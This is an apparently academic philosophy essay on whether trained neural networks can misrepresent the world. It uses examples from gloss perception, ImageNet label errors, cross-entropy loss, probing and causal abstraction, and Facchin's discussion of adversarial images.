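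Orientation gives a related reason for caution about inferring priors from behaviour. People notice small tilts away from horizontal or vertical more easily than away from a diagonal. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* explains how researchers can infer a prior from such differences. If the visual system uses limited resources efficiently, its sensitivity to an orientation should be proportional to how common that orientation is. Someone twice as sensitive near vertical as near a diagonal would then have a prior that makes vertical twice as probable as the diagonal.

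In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (2022), Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects are also more sensitive to common features. They proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, favours such features even when nothing limits the network's resources. So a system can have the sensitivity that efficient coding predicts just because of how it learned.

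MotionNet shows how the inference could go wrong. All eight directions of motion were equally common in its training, yet it was more sensitive to changes of direction around horizontal and vertical than around the diagonals. The same rule would therefore assign it a prior that favours horizontal and vertical motion. The preference actually came from the edges in the photographs. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45 degrees, the network's filters came to favour diagonal motion instead.

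### Why a network without labels predicted errors about gloss

A glossy surface reflects some light as a mirror does, which produces highlights. People judge gloss fairly well, but bumpier surfaces tend to look glossier to them than flatter ones of the same material. *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) compares two kinds of network trained on computer-generated images of bumpy surfaces. The *supervised* networks learned from images correctly labelled as high or low gloss. The *unsupervised* networks learned, without labels, to compress each image into ten numbers and to predict its pixels with the help of those numbers.

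Storrs and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the ten numbers to get a gloss value from an unsupervised network. The classifier found the boundary that best separated glossy surfaces from matte ones, and they used an image's distance from that boundary as its predicted gloss. Both kinds of network could sort new images into high and low gloss with over 99% accuracy.

Twenty people then rated 50 new surfaces with many degrees of gloss. The unsupervised networks matched these ratings better than the true reflectance did, accounting for 84% of the variance compared with 73%. The supervised networks accounted for only 40%.

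In another test, the bumps grew deeper over seven images while the material stayed the same. People usually judged the deeper bumps glossier, but in 7 of 20 sequences they rated bumps of medium depth glossiest. The unsupervised networks correctly predicted which pattern would occur in 18 of the 20. The supervised networks mostly predicted the reverse of what people reported. Storrs and colleagues had chosen sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed, which makes it easier to tell which kind better matches people but exaggerates the usual gap between them.

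The supervised networks also misjudged degrees of gloss, but their errors differed from people's, so they did not fail because they were too accurate. The difference probably comes from what each kind of training rewards. A supervised network can use any feature that separates glossy from matte and ignore everything else. An unsupervised network has to summarise everything that makes the images differ, including material, lighting and the depth of the bumps. It can separate these causes only by their effects on the image, which overlap. Deeper bumps and glossier material, for example, can both change the size, sharpness and contrast of highlights. Where the effects are alike, the ten numbers partly combine the causes. Human infants also learn without being given the true reflectance of surfaces, so Storrs and colleagues suggest that people's errors arise in a similar way.

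The networks' predictions do not always match what people see. When the highlights are shifted sideways so that they no longer fit the bumps, people stop seeing them as gloss, but the networks' predicted gloss hardly changed. Storrs and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which contain little information about three-dimensional shape.

In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks directly on human judgements. They collected gloss matches from 295 people for 3,888 images. The average matches had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true reflectance, although people agreed closely with one another. A network with a single filter, which responds to bright blobs and diagonal streaks, had a correlation of 0.65 with people's matches. A much deeper network, trained on the true reflectance with many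 extra images, had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectance but less than 0.5 with people's matches.

A network trained on people's errors can be expected to reproduce them, but it is surprising that a single filter does so well. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that people probably judge gloss from simple image features, without inferring the surface's reflectance. If so, people may be roughly right about something else, such as how prominent the highlights are, rather than wrong about reflectance. (The lukewarm bath example raised the same doubt about the sense of temperature.) The matches cannot settle the question for gloss, because they show only which objects look equally glossy.

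### Who reads the output as speed or gloss?

In all these studies, researchers had to decide how to interpret a network's activity. A critic can therefore say that the network has no illusion until someone reads its output as an estimate. With the gloss networks, for example, Storrs and colleagues also recovered the lighting and the depth of the bumps from the same ten numbers. If the bumps get deeper and the ten numbers change, the change is an error if we read it as an increase in gloss but correct if we read it as an increase in depth.

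The same issue arises for a network based on the wiring of a fly's brain, described in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026). When a moving pattern keeps switching between light and dark, it can appear to move backwards, an effect called reverse-phi. The network shows this reversal, but the velocity that changes sign is computed by a decoder from the network's activity.

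Some evidence does not depend on an added decoder in this way. Storrs and colleagues changed the ten numbers in the direction their classifier associated with gloss and had the network generate new images from them. Twenty people ranked those images as increasingly glossy. So the network's own later stages use that direction to control how shiny an image looks, though the direction may correspond to highlights rather than reflectance.

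In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) looked for brightness illusions inside networks that remove noise from images. They found channels that respond differently to two regions that are physically the same but look different to people. Disabling these channels substantially changed the signal inside the network. This shows that the effect is present before the final output, but a difference between two responses does not by itself represent either region as having a particular brightness.

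Defenders of accuracy conditions can reply that a biased estimator must be a biased estimator *of* something. In statistics, the bias is

bias = average estimate − true value

so there is no bias without a quantity to be estimated. If a system gives 6.4 on average for a faint grating moving at 10 deg/s, its bias as an estimator of speed is −3.6 deg/s. But we could define another quantity, a mixture of speed and contrast, that equals 6.4 for this grating and matches the system's output for every other grating too. As an estimator of that quantity, the system has no bias at all. The reply is correct, but it assumes what the critic questions, that something makes speed the right quantity.

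The output's correlation with speed cannot be what makes it represent speed, because the output is even more closely correlated with a mixture of speed and contrast. How a system uses the estimate is a better guide. Catching an object and saying which of two gratings is faster, the combination that was a problem for Egan, both depend on speed and not on the mixture, so an error about speed could explain failures at both. Nothing further uses MotionNet's output, and only its labels connect it with speed. A fairer comparison would be a network that has to intercept moving objects as well as compare their speeds. Researchers could then show it faint gratings and test whether correcting one internal state removes the errors in both tasks.

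## Can labels and training objectives make a network's states correct or incorrect?

If MotionNet's output is about speed at all, that is because its training images were labelled with the speed. Its *training objective*, the quantity that learning improves by adjusting the weights, measures how well its answers fit those labels. The labels may therefore set a standard for whether the answers are correct, so that nobody has to decide afterwards how to interpret the network's activity.

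### Why the best output is an honest probability

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and other things, and for one photograph it outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for other. The usual measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*, −ln p, where p is the network's output for the labelled category. If the label is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If the label is "dog", it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

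In most classifiers, the last layer produces a score for each category, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the label is "cat" and the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to cat and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two categories. Training pushes the cat score up in proportion to 0.3, the difference between 0.7 and 1, and pushes the other two scores down in proportion to 0.2 and 0.1.

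Training involves many photographs, and some look so alike that the network gives them the same output. Suppose that 60% of the photographs in such a group have the label "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "other". The outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then have an average loss of

0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.93

A more confident output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85. The lowest possible average is 0.90, which the network achieves by outputting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true proportions of the labels.

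This holds in general. Let pᵢ be the true probability of each label given the image and qᵢ the network's output for it. Compared with outputting the true probabilities, the extra loss is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). Since ln x is never greater than x − 1,

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 1 − 1 = 0

So the extra loss is never negative, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ.

This looks like a norm of accuracy. A weather forecaster whose pay depended on the same formula would do best to state the real chance of rain. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) similarly connects meaning to training. It assigns a "semantics" to any function, but holds that this semantics can represent something accurately only if the function arose from optimising an objective.

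However, the probabilities in the proof are probabilities of *labels*. If 30% of the photographs are labeled "dog" but only 10% show a dog, the best output for "dog" is still 0.3.

### A snake with the wrong label

ImageNet contains a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the snake is really a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. They confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

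A network's answer to this photograph can agree with the label, be true of the snake, or have a low loss. The outputs in the table are invented, and the remaining probability goes to other categories.

| Output | Top answer agrees with the label | Top answer is true of the snake | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viper 0.90, sidewinder 0.05 | Yes | No | 0.11 |
| Sidewinder 0.90, viper 0.05 | No | Yes | 3.00 |
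| Viper 0.40, sidewinder 0.35 | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Sidewinder 0.50, viper 0.45 | No | Yes | 0.80 |

In the last two rows, the answer that disagrees with the label has the lower loss, because the loss depends only on the number the network gives "viper", while agreement depends on whether that number is the highest. Neither the loss nor the agreement depends on what kind of snake is in the picture.

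Wrong labels are common in benchmark test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then showed each flagged example to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. By this measure, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet's validation images and about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. Most of the five people agreed on a single different label for only about half of the ImageNet errors.

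Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. That figure includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing in any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images have more than one correct label.

Many of the errors come from how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. They searched the internet for a category and asked people whether each picture showed it (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, *Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020). Someone who sees a feather boa and is asked only whether it is a quill may well say yes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the training images were labeled the same way, so a network can learn the mistakes.

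Networks do learn labelling errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Volkov and colleagues' results fit this pattern. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, matched about 91% of the original labels but was right on only 36% of the images whose single correct label differs from the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, matched only 73% of the original labels but was right on about 46% of those images.

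Networks can also be more accurate than their labels. Beyer and colleagues found that when a recent network disagreed with the ImageNet label and people accepted only one of the two answers, they more often accepted the network's. This can happen when labelling mistakes are scattered. If 10% of sidewinder photographs have wrong labels spread over many categories, "sidewinder" is still by far the most probable label, so a network that minimises its loss will answer correctly. Mistakes that the labelling procedure makes repeatedly do not cancel out in this way.

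A network's answer can be true and still not match the label, even when the label is also true. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has a category for each. According to Beyer and colleagues, a network that picked one of the true answers at random would match the label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two of the networks they tested matched it 71% of the time, because those networks had learned which true answer ImageNet's labeling procedure tends to produce.

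If labels were the only standard, no label could be wrong. The people who check ImageNet compare its labels with what the pictures show. People decide what a label such as "sidewinder" means, but not which snakes fit that meaning. The checkers also have to settle what labels mean, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, or whether a barbershop picture shows a television if it is visible only in a mirror. Volkov and colleagues kept revising their definitions as such cases came up.

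### Rendered scenes and training without labels

Engineers can avoid mistaken labels by using rendered scenes. If a program draws discs and labels each picture with the width it used to draw the disc, the label cannot be wrong. But that is the width of a simulated disc, so something else has to make the network's answers about real discs correct or incorrect.

Even when every label is correct, a network can minimize its loss by giving a wrong answer. Suppose an image fits both a 2.1 cm disc and a 4.2 cm one. If the loss is the square of the error, the output with the lowest expected loss is a weighted average of the two widths, even if no disc in the training set has that width.

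Labels also don't determine what the network responds to. If every training disc stands on the same floor, the more distant ones appear higher in the picture, and a network could use height in the picture to work out width. It would be right about every training image but wrong about a disc hanging in mid-air. The labels fit both "width" and "width, if the disc is standing on the floor".

In *self-supervised* training, the data already contain the answers, so nobody has to supply them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give three examples of such objectives: predicting the next piece of a text, filling in hidden patches of an image, and matching images with their accompanying texts. For a network that fills in patches, the correct answer is a set of pixel values. Pixels correspond to the proximal stimulus, so this objective makes the output right or wrong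 about the light, not the scene.

A training objective can favour states that track the scene. When a camera moves sideways, the image of a nearby disc shifts further than that of a distant one, so a network that predicts the next frame of a video will do better if some state in it varies with distance. But the objective scores only the predicted pixels, not how well that state matches the distance.

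Training on text raises the same issue. Suppose that "the capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in 70% of the training texts and with "Sydney" in 30%. By the earlier proof about labels, the loss is lowest when the network gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, so a network that gave Sydney no chance would have a higher loss. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argues that language models perform only linguistic tasks, which limits what they can represent.

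Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that predicting text sets only a standard internal to text, but they think later training can add a standard that involves the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training favours answers that the second network scores highly. The people ranking answers are usually told to prefer truthful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of making true statements, so it misrepresents the world when it makes a false one.

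The mislabelled snake points to an objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Training on human feedback favours answers that people rank highly, so if those people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will favour "Sydney". Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a network may have the function of producing truths even if the process that gave it that function was imperfect. But they then need a reason to say that its function is to produce truths rather than answers that people approve of.

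### Designers, training or nothing at all

That reason might come from what people use the network for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it learned by predicting text.

This account gives definite answers, but they depend on the user. Suppose a hiker uses a network to identify snakes, while ImageNet's maintainers use a copy of it to predict which labels their old procedure would have produced. If both copies answer "viper" for the sidewinder, only the hiker's copy is wrong, even though the weights, picture and processing are the same. Egan similarly says that an intentional gloss varies with the purpose of an explanation.

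The account also implies that the thermostat's metal strip misrepresents the room when a lamp warms the strip. Burge would say that calling this misrepresentation adds nothing to the physical explanation. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that researchers who study networks' inner workings want to explain how well networks perform the tasks we use them for. That explains why we call the hiker's result a failure, but the result has the same cause in the maintainers' copy, where it isn't a failure.

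Others think the network's history sets the standard. On Dretske's account, as Stich summarises it, conditioning can make an inner state C cause a movement *because* C indicates some condition F. Indicating F then becomes C's function, and C represents F. For Shea, the outcomes that count as successes are *task functions*, which are roughly outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that either evolution, learning or the organism's survival has stabilised or someone designed the system to produce. Correct representation then helps to explain success, and misrepresentation helps to explain failure. Shea thinks it is up to the theorist to choose which outcomes count as successes, and that cognitive scientists are not the authority on this. Burge and Rescorla rely more heavily on the science itself.

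Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the historical approach to networks. They compare training to natural selection and say that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. But weights reduce the loss by matching the labels. If most sidewinder photographs in the training set had the label "viper", training kept the weights that produce "viper" for sidewinders because they produced it, so that answer counts as a success by this standard.

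A defender of the historical approach can say that the labels usually match the animals, so training also stabilised true answers. But if the snakes had been different and the pictures and labels the same, training would have produced the same weights, whereas different labels would have produced different weights. This favours the view that training made the network's answers fit the labels rather than the animals.

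For inner states, there are even more options for what counts as correct. In the imaginary network that answers "chair" whenever it detects carpet, training kept the unit that responds to carpet because carpets and the label "chair" went together. The unit indicated carpet, but also a certain texture in the image and, less reliably, a chair. When it responds to a carpet in an empty room, it is wrong if its function is to indicate chairs and right if its function is to indicate carpets, and the label does not settle which function it has. Landau and Keren connect such cases with Fodor's *disjunction problem*, the problem of explaining why a state that both dogs and badly lit horses can cause represents dogs rather than dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories based on history have persistent trouble making content definite while allowing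 for error.

History also seems irrelevant to how a network works now. If a random-number generator produced the same file of weights as training did, then on the historical accounts the network's states would never have been selected for anything. Yet it would give the same answer to every picture, by the same steps. Cao notes that dependence on history fits poorly with the practice of neuroscientists and psychologists, who posit representations freely. Dropping history creates problems too, and *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) presents a dilemma for every theory that bases content on function without appealing to history.

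A more sceptical view is that nothing in the network is correct or incorrect. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that organisms achieve a connection to the world through encounters that matter to them. But he thinks simple minds do this without representational content, so he would probably also reject Burge's claim that a bee's vision represents flowers. Someone who accepts the case for representation from vision science therefore needs a different reason to deny that a network's states can be correct or incorrect.

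Labels are never part of the network, but this does not show that they cannot make its states correct or incorrect. A separate program compares the labels with the network's outputs, and they are not needed after training. A frog's brain also contains no record of which of its ancestors survived. If that history can set a standard of correctness for the frog's states, the standard does not have to be stored in the frog.

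### From the answer to the states behind it

Even if labels, users or history make a network's answers correct or incorrect, that doesn't settle whether any of its states between the image and the answer are also correct or incorrect.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* says that a component has a function if it contributes to what the whole system is for. The philosopher Hurshman had objected that engineers cannot intend anything for the parts of a network they do not understand. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because this helped the concrete do its job.

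The disc shows how little the standard for the answer says about the parts. A network could calculate a disc's width by multiplying two inner values, one for the distance and one for the angle:

width = d × f, where f = 2·tan(θ/2)

If d is 60 for a disc 120 cm away, the answer is half what it should be, and a reader of the formula can see that d is wrong. But increasing either d or f by 1% raises the answer by 1%, and so reduces the loss by the same amount. The learning procedure will tend to increase both, although f was already right.

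Other training images will correct only some of this. Suppose one inner value is the distance multiplied by the brightness of the image, and the other is f divided by the brightness. The brightness cancels out, so the network gets every width right, although neither value tracks distance or angle alone. No label for width could distinguish this network from one that keeps distance and angle separate.

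A second task could limit how the network's inner state can vary without causing errors. If the network also had to report the distance, and read it directly from the first value, its reports would be wrong whenever the brightness changed. An inner state that serves several outputs has fewer ways to vary without causing errors, just as a single estimate of speed would if it guided both a catch and a verbal judgment.

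A standard for a network's answers can apply to its inner states only because of how that particular network produces those answers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a network that compares facial expressions might give a wrong label because part of it misrepresents two faces as having the same expression. Only tests of the network's inner states could support that claim.

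### Natural selection and supervised training

Burge separates accuracy from biological function because selection favours what helps an animal survive, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose that a predator causes 5% of rustles in the grass, and that running away takes so little effort that an animal does best to run every time. An animal whose brain treats every rustle as a predator does just as well as one that puts the chance at 5% and runs anyway. Supervised training, by contrast, seems to favour something much closer to accuracy.

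Cross-entropy loss separates estimating the probability of a predator from deciding whether to run. If the labels are "predator" and "no predator", and a predator is present in 5% of cases, an output of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.20, while an output of 0.99 has an average loss of about 4.4. Training therefore favours the true probability, and whoever uses the output decides whether to run.

This depends on the engineer's choice of objective. An engineer who worries about missed predators can multiply the loss for those cases by a weight, w. The best output is then

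0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95)

If w is 19, the best output is 0.5, ten times the true probability. Training then favours overestimating the probability of a predator, much as natural selection might.

People also learn to see without anyone labelling the gloss or size of things. In the study by Storrs and colleagues, networks trained on correct gloss labels matched people's judgements less well than networks trained without labels. If labels were the main source of correctness, it would be hard to explain how human visual states came to be correct or incorrect.

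Burge holds that the accuracy of vision does not depend on a history of reward, so on his view a better reward would not supply it. An engineer can adjust a thermostat's screw until the heating comes on exactly when a good thermometer reads 19 degrees. This is supervised training with one weight and correct labels. It makes the thermostat more reliable, but the strip, the screw and the heat still explain everything it does.

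## Do explanations of how trained networks work need misrepresentation?

Unlike with a brain, researchers can record every unit in a trained network, change any unit by any amount, and run the network on the same picture again. If explanations of networks need inner states that can be wrong, researchers should be able to find those states and check how much citing their errors improves the explanation. Much of this work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them.

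### Information, use and misrepresentation

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation in a network a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), wants a notion that helps to explain what a network does. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess that suggestion, we need to know what it would be for a model to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

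- *Information*: the pattern bears information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She wrote these conditions for language models, but they apply to vision too. For example, a network might report the width of a disc in a photograph. Researchers can test whether one of its layers also carries information about the disc's distance. They give the network pictures taken at known distances and fit a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts the distance from the layer's activations. If the probe also predicts well on new pictures, the layer meets the information condition. But the network may not use that information. A probe might just as easily recover the colour of the wall behind the disc, which the network may not use either.

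Researchers can test whether the network uses the information about distance by changing its activations. They can remove that information while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, which Harding calls *ablating* it, and see whether the network's answers get worse. They can also shift the activations until the probe's reading goes from 60 cm to 120 cm. If the network uses distance to work out width, its answer for a 2.1 cm disc at 60 cm should then rise to about 4.2 cm.

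The misrepresentation condition matters when the network fails. Suppose the network answers 2.1 cm for the 4.2 cm disc at 120 cm, and the probe gives the disc's distance as 60 cm. The probe might be wrong, so researchers set the activations to the pattern that normally goes with 120 cm. If the answer becomes 4.2 cm, the later layers had been processing the disc as if it were 60 cm away. Harding holds that a representation is incorrect because it leads the rest of the system to process an input as though it had a property it lacks.

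The thermostat next to a lamp meets all three conditions, since its metal strip carries information about the room, controls the heating, and can keep the heating off when the room is cold. Harding treats her conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, so this example need not count against her view. But a state can therefore meet her conditions and still fail Burge's test, which asks whether citing the error improves the explanation.

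Others would drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a state need not be capable of error to count as representing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant for its purposes because it already requires accuracy and use. If a network relies on a state that tracks distance imperfectly, the state will sometimes lead it to a wrong answer, so the third condition adds little to the other two. But even if we don't need the possibility of error to decide whether a state represents distance, we might still need an actual error in that state to explain why the network got a particular disc wrong.

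### What "representation" means in machine learning

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort scientists' and philosophers' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and at level 3 the system must actually use it.

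Level 1 does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right, but their visual states still carry as much information about where things are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that, on Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that a disc is near only if the disc is near. At level 2, an assumption about the task supplies a standard of correctness. Suppose that a brain area responds identically to faces and to electric sockets that look like faces. At level 1 it represents "face or face-like object" and is right about both, but if its job is to help identify people, it is wrong about the sockets. Baker and colleagues concede that level 2 cannot settle disagreements about what the job is. At level 3, researchers start from a particular failure, such as a robot hand closing where there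 is no object, and look for the state that functioned as if an object were there.

A lot of machine learning research stays at level 1. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, large networks come to represent things alike because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence comes from measuring whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. If both treat a sidewinder as similar to horned vipers, the measure goes up, whether or not either network has mistaken it for one. Landau and Keren conclude that such methods cannot distinguish accurate representation from error. They also report a 2026 study in which much of the apparent convergence disappeared after researchers corrected for chance similarities, which become more common as networks grow.

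Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define misrepresentation formally. Let h be the activations that a picture x produces, π(h) the signal that some procedure reads off from them, and π̄(x) the true signal. Provided that the procedure gets at least some different signals right, h misrepresents the signal if

π(h) ≠ π̄(x)

If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is the readout, and the state in their visual cortex misrepresents the rope.

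The definition is clear, but it makes error depend on which readout the researcher chooses. Onoo and colleagues read out a vision network's activations by having a computer search for a picture that would produce them. In one network, the search recovered pictures accurately from the lower and middle layers even after added noise had reduced the correlation with the original activations to 0.3. The network itself contains no such search, and its later layers might respond differently to the noisy activations. What a researcher can recover from the activations is therefore poor evidence of how the network represents the picture.

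Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input, which conflates the vehicle of a representation with its content. They also argue that explanations in terms of features are representational, because they explain behaviour by inner components whose function is to encode information about things outside the network. Burge would need more evidence to accept that these explanations are representational, because he holds that a state can have the function of registering information without being accurate or inaccurate.

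### Matching a network to an algorithm

A probe tests for one suspected quantity at a time, whereas *causal abstraction* compares a network's whole procedure with a simpler algorithm. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard illustrate it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task in which someone sees two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does.

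The method starts with a high-level model, which here has three steps. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ. B₂ is 1 if the two facial expressions match and 0 if they differ. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Next comes a mapping from the network's states to the model's variables. In a slightly simplified version of the small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, each shape and face is a number, a is the difference between the two shapes, and b is the difference between the two faces. The network then calculates

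y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and answers "yes" if y is 0 or less. The mapping says that B₁ is 1 when a is 0, and that B₂ is 1 when b is 0.

Finally, interventions on the two must agree. Suppose that both pairs differ, so a and b are both 1. Then y is −1.98 and the network answers "yes", as the model does. Now change B₂ to 1 in the model, as if the faces matched. The model's answer becomes "no". The corresponding change in the network sets b to 0, which makes y 0.01, so the network also answers "no". If L is the network, H the high-level model and i a change to the network, the general requirement is

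τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's states into the model's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the model. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the translated change in the model.

In trained networks, units correspond less neatly to variables. Geiger and others trained a network on this kind of task but could not match groups of its units directly to B₁ and B₂. They found a match after rotating the axes of a layer, so that each new axis combined several units. For example, one unit might follow B₁ + B₂ and another B₁ − B₂. Neither unit alone tracks B₂, whether the faces match, but half the difference between them does.

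The choice of translations matters. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, then under weak assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues can accept this result because they think an implementation explains a system only if it helps predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, a child who really compares the two relations should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down.

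### Does the misrepresentation explain the wrong answer?

Suppose a trained network fits the model except for one pair of faces, whose expressions differ. That pair puts the network in the state that normally goes with matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that it went wrong because it misrepresented the faces as matching.

But a rival model has the exception built in, so its B₂ is 1 if the faces match *or* if they are this particular pair. The rival fits the network perfectly, and under it nothing inside the network is in error. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the rival. We can claim that the network misrepresents the faces only if we prefer a model that fits less well. They suggest two possible reasons to prefer that model. It is simpler, and the larger system may tend to correct itself towards it if the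 system treats the wrong answer as an error.

Simplicity is a fair reason to reject the rival if the exception is isolated, since the rival doesn't explain why that pair is special and would need another clause for each new exception. But there may be a better rival. Suppose the network compares only the mouths, and the two faces have the same mouth but different eyes. Its state is then right about the mouths. This description explains both the successes and the failure, and predicts the same error for other faces with the same mouth. In that case, saying that the network misrepresented the expressions only redescribes its wrong answer.

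The disc is a better case for misrepresentation. The network's answer of 2.1 cm follows from its distance state and the size of the image, so we don't need the real distance to explain why it gave *that* answer. We do need it to explain why the answer is half what it should be. Even so, with only one answer to explain, we could locate the fault in the distance or in the angle. Let the network also say whether an arm 80 cm long could reach the disc:

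| | Distance state | Width | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 60 cm | 2.1 cm | Yes |
| Distance state changed to 120 cm | 120 cm | 4.2 cm | No |
| Angle state doubled instead | 60 cm | 4.2 cm | Yes |
| Correct answers | | 4.2 cm | No |

Doubling the angle state corrects the network's answer about width but not its answer about reach. If the network has misrepresented the distance, a single change to its distance state corrects both, and researchers can test this on other pictures. Predicting which change will correct both answers requires picking the state that goes with the disc's actual distance, which looks like an accuracy condition. This applies even to a critic who says only that the network was in the state that discs at 60 cm usually cause.

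This argument also bears on the thermostat, which seems to differ from a large network only in degree. Suppose the thermostat's strip also moves a dial. If a nearby lamp warms the strip, the heating stays off and the dial reads too high, and cooling the strip fixes both faults. The warm strip clearly causes both, so saying that it misrepresents the room's temperature adds nothing. In a large network, many patterns of activation could correspond to the same distance, and researchers may have no simpler way to say what those patterns have in common than that they represent that distance.

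### Facchin's adversarial images

Facchin thinks adversarial images are a counterexample to Egan's view that the explanation comes from mathematics and facts about the environment, and that content is only a gloss on it. These are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but a classifier confidently puts them in the wrong category.

He argues that mathematics can explain a pattern of failures only if the two vary together. If the system that controls someone's arm calculates too large a movement, their hand overshoots the cup, and the larger the mistake, the further it overshoots. He finds no such correlation with adversarial images. An image that fools one network will often fool another in the same way, even if they differ in their weights, number of layers and training pictures, and therefore in their mathematics.

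Facchin says that researchers explain these errors by what the networks represent. Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people can guess, well above chance, which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. They suggested that networks do not distinguish between looking *like* something and appearing to *be* it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed the same year that networks rely on features that help classify pictures but that slight changes can disrupt.

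Egan's best reply starts from Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, which defines features mathematically. Suppose that, compared with an average photograph, photographs of cats are brighter by 0.01 at 10,000 pixels and photographs of dogs are darker by 0.01 at the same pixels. The differences add up to +100 for a cat and −100 for a dog, so the total predicts the label very well. Darkening each of those pixels by 0.02, which nobody would notice, gives a cat the total of a dog. Two networks could both rely on this total but calculate it with different weights, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 6.

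Facchin anticipates that someone might explain these failures by appealing to the environment. He answers that the same images also fool networks trained on different pictures, but two collections of photographs can share the same faint pattern. He adds that what counts as a slight change depends on what people find similar. Our sense of similarity explains why the failure surprises us, but it doesn't explain why the network answers "dog". He also notes that nobody predicted these failures, although researchers already knew what function a classifier computes. They knew that it computes a probability for each category, but that is different from knowing the result for every possible picture.

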